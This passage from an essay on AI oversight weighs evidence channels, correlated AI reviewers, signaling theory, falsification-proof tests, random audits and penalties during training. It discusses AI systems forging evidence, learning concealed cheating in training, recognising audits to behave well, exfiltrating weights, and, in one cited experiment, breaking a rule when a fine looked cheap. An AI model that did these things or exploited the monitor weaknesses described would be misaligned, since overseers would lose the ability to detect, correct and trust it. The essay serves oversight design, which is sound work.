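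So the proposal looks most promising when the "world" being modeled is something people built. Proving that a program never sends data outside the company's network requires a model of a programming language and some hardware, both of which are documented. It would be harder to prove that an AI's business plan won't hurt anyone, because that would require a model of everyone the plan might affect and a formal definition of hurting them.

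## How much do extra channels, costs and surprise inspections add?

Most claims about an AI's conduct have no checkable proof. An overseer can still make forgery harder by collecting evidence from several sources, relying on evidence that takes substantial resources to fake, or inspecting a random sample of the AI's work. A forger may get past any of these measures, so it matters how much harder each one makes forgery.

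### Five channels and one shared cause

Suppose an AI that manages a warehouse reports that a delivery arrived. The overseer checks five channels: a camera, a scale, the driver's signature, the supplier's invoice and a stock count. The AI can forge each with probability 0.1. If its successes are independent, it forges all five with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that defeats all five at once, such as a stolen password for the computer that stores all the records. That cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which leaves 0.09 per channel for separate failures. With n channels,

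P(all forged) ≈ 0.01 + 0.09ⁿ

| Channels | Independent | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

With five channels, the shared cause makes a complete forgery about 1,000 times as likely as it would be otherwise, and channels after the third add almost no protection. If the overseer reduced the fraction of failures due to the shared cause from a tenth to a hundredth, perhaps by storing the records on separate computers, the risk of a complete forgery with five channels would fall to about 0.1%.

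Nuclear engineers have planned for decades for common-cause failures, in which one event disables several backups at once. They often use a checklist about how the system is designed and run to estimate what fraction of failures will be shared in this way. Such an estimate may be too low for an AI, because an AI trying to forge evidence would look for a weakness that all the channels share, such as a common password, whereas a flood hits a shared weakness only by chance.

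Extra channels also lead the overseer to question more honest parties. If each of the five channels raises a false alarm on 2% of genuine deliveries, and she requires all five to agree, she will question almost 10% of genuine deliveries.

### Ten AI reviewers

Some developers have several language models review an AI's work and accept the majority verdict. Each reviewer is a channel, and the shared cause is whatever makes them all miss the same mistake.

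*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question agreed on the wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

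A formula from survey statistics turns this overlap into an effective number of independent reviewers:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

k is the number of reviewers, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always err together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured ρ for models that chose the better of two answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts.

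| Reviewers | ρ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Three forecasting models | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |

The effective number of reviewers stays below 1/ρ no matter how many there are, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.39, a thousand models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

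Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. All nine were wrong on 51 items, including those 29, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed about many items, so some of these errors may be defensible. But Kohli found about the same effective number (2.0) on a task of choosing the better of two answers.

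The three frontier models in the table were right 91% to 93% of the time. If each has an error rate of 8% and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, then when one is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time. An overseer who asks a second frontier model therefore catches less than half of the first one's errors. Choosing a model from another company hardly helps, because Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

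Adding weaker models increased independence more. Frontier and open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five open-weight reviewers to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of reviewers, a measure of independence, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a more independent panel can be less accurate. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models in the table on their own.

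None of these models was trying to get errors past a reviewer. If a forger revises its work until one model accepts it, the others will probably accept much of it too. The risk is greatest when the author and reviewer are closely related models. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because a judge accepts a wrong answer it would have given itself.

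Giving the reviewers different evidence is probably more useful. One might read an agent's code while another runs secret tests on it and a person phones the customer. Hossain and colleagues also recommend measuring how often the reviewers make the same mistakes on a small set of examples with trusted answers, so that the overseer knows how far to trust a unanimous verdict.

### When faking costs more than it gains

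The economist Michael Spence worked out when expensive evidence can be trusted in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and the others 2, but the employer can't tell which are which. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but y units of it cost a less productive applicant y and a more productive one y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else.

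If y* is the required level of education, a less productive worker will not get it when 1 > 2 − y*, or y* > 1, and a more productive worker will get it when 2 − y*/2 > 1, or y* < 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly. In general, a signal separates two types only if the wrong type would lose more by faking it than it would gain, while the right type still gains by sending it.

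If a new tool cut everyone's education costs to a tenth, the employer could require between 10 and 20 units and still tell the groups apart. If the tool made education equally cheap for both groups, no requirement would separate them. So cheap signals can still work as long as they stay much cheaper for the type they are meant to identify.

Education works as a signal in the example because ability makes it easier to get. But overseers mostly want to know about an AI's aims, and good aims don't make a tidy log any easier to write. A signal could still distinguish good aims from bad ones if sending it required a bad AI to give up something it wanted, such as a real chance to copy itself to an outside server. Even then, a patient AI might let the chance go because it expected a better one later.

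Hiring shows what happens when AI makes a signal easy to produce. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, an online marketplace that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The tool made letters fit the job posts better, but the correlation between a letter's fit and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Employers turned to work histories instead. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from the same site to simulate a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These two figures depend on the simulation's model, whereas the 52% fall was observed.

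In a podcast about his paper *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill explains that AI can blur the differences between applicants or make them clearer, depending on who gains most from using it. This agrees with Spence's condition, because a tool that helps strong applicants more than weak ones widens the gap between their signaling costs.

### A test that allows for cheating

In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) studied how best to design a test when the party being tested can falsify its inputs. One of their examples is a carmaker whose software lowers emissions during official tests. The carmaker knows how the test works, wants approval however dirty the car is, and can secretly make the car look cleaner at a cost that grows with how much it falsifies. The regulator gains from approving clean cars and loses from approving dirty ones, in proportion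 to how far each car is from the legal limit.

The result needs two more assumptions about costs. One big lie must cost no more than two smaller lies that add up to it. And for a car that breaks the limit, looking as clean as possible must cost more than looking as dirty as possible.

Suppose cars are spread evenly from 5 points worse than the legal limit to 3 points better, approval is worth 1 to the carmaker, and each point of faking costs 0.5. The regulator should then demand a result 2 points better than the limit. A car slightly worse than the limit needs more than 2 points of faking, which costs more than approval is worth. A car half a point better than the limit needs only 1.5 points, at a cost of 0.75, so its maker fakes the difference. The test therefore passes exactly the cars that meet the limit. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this *productive falsification*, and they prove that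 the best test has to rely on it.

As faking gets cheaper, the best test gets worse:

| Cost per point of faking | Required result | Clean cars approved | Cars just over the limit approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 points better | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 3 points better | 100% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 3 points better | 60% | 30% |
| 0 | Irrelevant | 0% | 0% |

At a cost of 0.25, even the strictest possible requirement doesn't deter faking. The maker of a car just over the limit could fake a pass for 0.75 and still come out 0.25 ahead. The regulator does best to approve a quarter of such cars without any faking. Their makers then gain nothing by faking, which would have got all of these cars approved. At a cost of 0.1, the regulator also has to reject some clean cars to make approval less tempting to the makers of very dirty ones. When faking is free, the test provides no information, so the regulator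 should reject every car because the average one is dirty.

A verifier's checks become less useful as AI makes faking easier. Stricter standards work for a while, but then they start to hurt honest parties, and eventually only detecting the faking itself helps. Perez-Richet and Skreta found that such detection helps most when faking is easy.

The model fits AI oversight imperfectly. It assumes the regulator knows the cost of faking, but an overseer may have little idea how hard faking is for a new AI system. Productive falsification would also teach acceptable AI systems to exaggerate by rewarding them for it.

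Repeating the test doesn't remove the problem of manipulation. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) studied an employer who keeps testing a worker on probation, and found that the need to deter manipulation limits how intensively the employer can test. This makes sense because a more decisive test gives the worker more reason to cheat.

### How often to inspect

An overseer who can't make faking expensive in advance can try to make it expensive afterwards. Let p be the probability that she audits an action, G what the AI gains from a bad action that goes unnoticed, and F what it loses if she catches it. If an audit always recognises a bad action, misbehaving doesn't pay as long as

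pF > (1 − p)G, which means p > G / (G + F)

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for arms control. If the penalty is nine times the gain, the overseer has to audit more than 10% of actions. If she audits only 2%, the penalty has to be more than 49 times the gain.

The number of bad actions matters as well. If an AI takes 100 of them and the overseer audits 2% of all actions at random, the chance that she catches at least one is

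1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If the AI needs only one bad action, the chance of catching it is 2%. Random audits are therefore good for finding an agent that regularly oversells its work, but very poor at stopping one that sends its weights to an outside server once. Irreversible actions need a check every time, before they take effect. Avenhaus makes a milder version of this point about arms control, arguing that inspectors should put more effort into the places where a cheater has the most to gain.

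Audits also have to come as a surprise. Avenhaus reports that Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines from ticket inspections brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests one reason was that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets. An AI that can tell when it is being evaluated has the same advantage. If it recognises half of the audits in time to behave well, auditing 2% of its actions deters it no more than auditing 1% by surprise.

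An overseer has to keep the timing of surprise audits secret but can reveal their overall rate. If everyone behaves, audits look like a waste of money, but an overseer who cuts them back makes cheating worthwhile again. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes how an inspector can move first by announcing a strategy and committing to it.

Without such a commitment, a harsher penalty should in theory lead auditors to check less often and leave the rate of misbehaviour unchanged. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties". In laboratory experiments, people did inspect less when punishments were higher, but offenders responded to the punishments more than the theory predicts.

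### What could punish an AI?

A fine deters a fare dodger who wants to keep their money. The closest equivalent for an AI is a lower reward during training, which changes a model's behaviour whether or not the model cares about anything. But a lower reward, like a penalty tied to a probe, may only teach the model to avoid detection.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) gives a simple mathematical model. Cheating earns a reward of 1 unless a monitor detects it. Suppose the monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, that any cheating lowers the AI's return by 0.05, and that concealment lowers it by another 0.05. Open cheating then earns 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05 on average, and concealed cheating earns 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6. If honest work would earn 0.8, the AI works honestly on tasks it is sure it can solve. On a task it can't solve, honesty earns nothing, so training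 favours concealed cheating. To prevent this, the monitor would have to detect more than 90% of concealed cheating.

Hochberg suggests removing the reward for cheating, for instance by fixing the flaw that makes cheating possible. Another option is to reward the AI for reporting that a task can't be solved. In the example, the reward for an honest report would have to exceed 0.6, and the developer would have to check some reports so that the AI didn't call every hard task impossible. These results come from equations, and real training may behave differently.

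Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested audits in real training, using a flawed reward model to train a small language model. Random audits replaced the flawed score with one from better reward models and fined the language model if the flawed score had been much too high. The average fine was the same in each version, so the deterrence condition gives little reason to expect a difference. AI judges then compared the model's answers from before and after this training.

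| Share of answers audited | Size of fine | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Rare, severe audits barely helped. Wang and colleagues say this is partly because a few huge fines dominate the training updates and make learning erratic. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to large ones, but it is a reason to prefer frequent, mild audits.

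After training, an overseer could threaten to restrict an AI's permissions, retrain it or shut it down. These threats deter only an AI that has something to lose, and an AI that expects its developer to replace it next month anyway has little. The AI may also have an enormous amount to gain if a successful bad action would put it beyond anyone's control. If the gain is 1,000 times the penalty, the overseer would have to audit more than 99.9% of actions to deter the AI.

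Telling an AI about a penalty can make it less likely to comply. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier for a company whose rules required a certified one. Certified suppliers cost at least $2,400 more than the cheapest supplier. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the models always or nearly always obeyed, and none fell below 83%. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, but stayed at 100% for several others.

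The models that broke the rule seem to have treated the fine as a price, and paying it was cheaper than complying. The company would have paid the fine, so the experiment can't show how a model responds to a threat against itself. But it suggests that an overseer shouldn't mention a penalty too small to deter.

### What the auditor looks at

The deterrence condition assumed that an audit always detects a bad action. If audits detect only a share q of the bad actions they cover, the overseer has to replace the audit probability p with p × q. Suppose she reads every log that an agent writes about its work, and the logs reveal 5% of its bad actions. If she instead redid a random fifth of the tasks on a computer that the agent can't reach, and this revealed 95% of the bad actions in those tasks, she would catch 19% of all bad actions with a fifth as many audits.

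An audit needs evidence the AI can't control, such as a physical stock count, a phone call to a customer or a sensor the AI doesn't know about. Such evidence can stop being an independent check once it is used in training. After Wang and colleagues' audits fed the better reward models' scores into training, those scores were no longer a neutral measure of the result, so separate judges gave the final verdict.

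The recruiter can get more reliable evidence by asking new hires to come to the office. Suppose video calls no longer help her tell humans from AIs, and 98 of her firm's 980 new hires are AI. If the firm invites a random 5% of the hires, or 49, to work at a desk for an afternoon, about five should be unable to come, and the chance that the sample contains at least one AI is over 99%. An AI could hire a stand-in for the day, but the stand-in would have to do the job in front of colleagues. Even if the chance of being invited deters no AI from applying, the visits will give the firm a fair estimate of how many of the new hires are AI.
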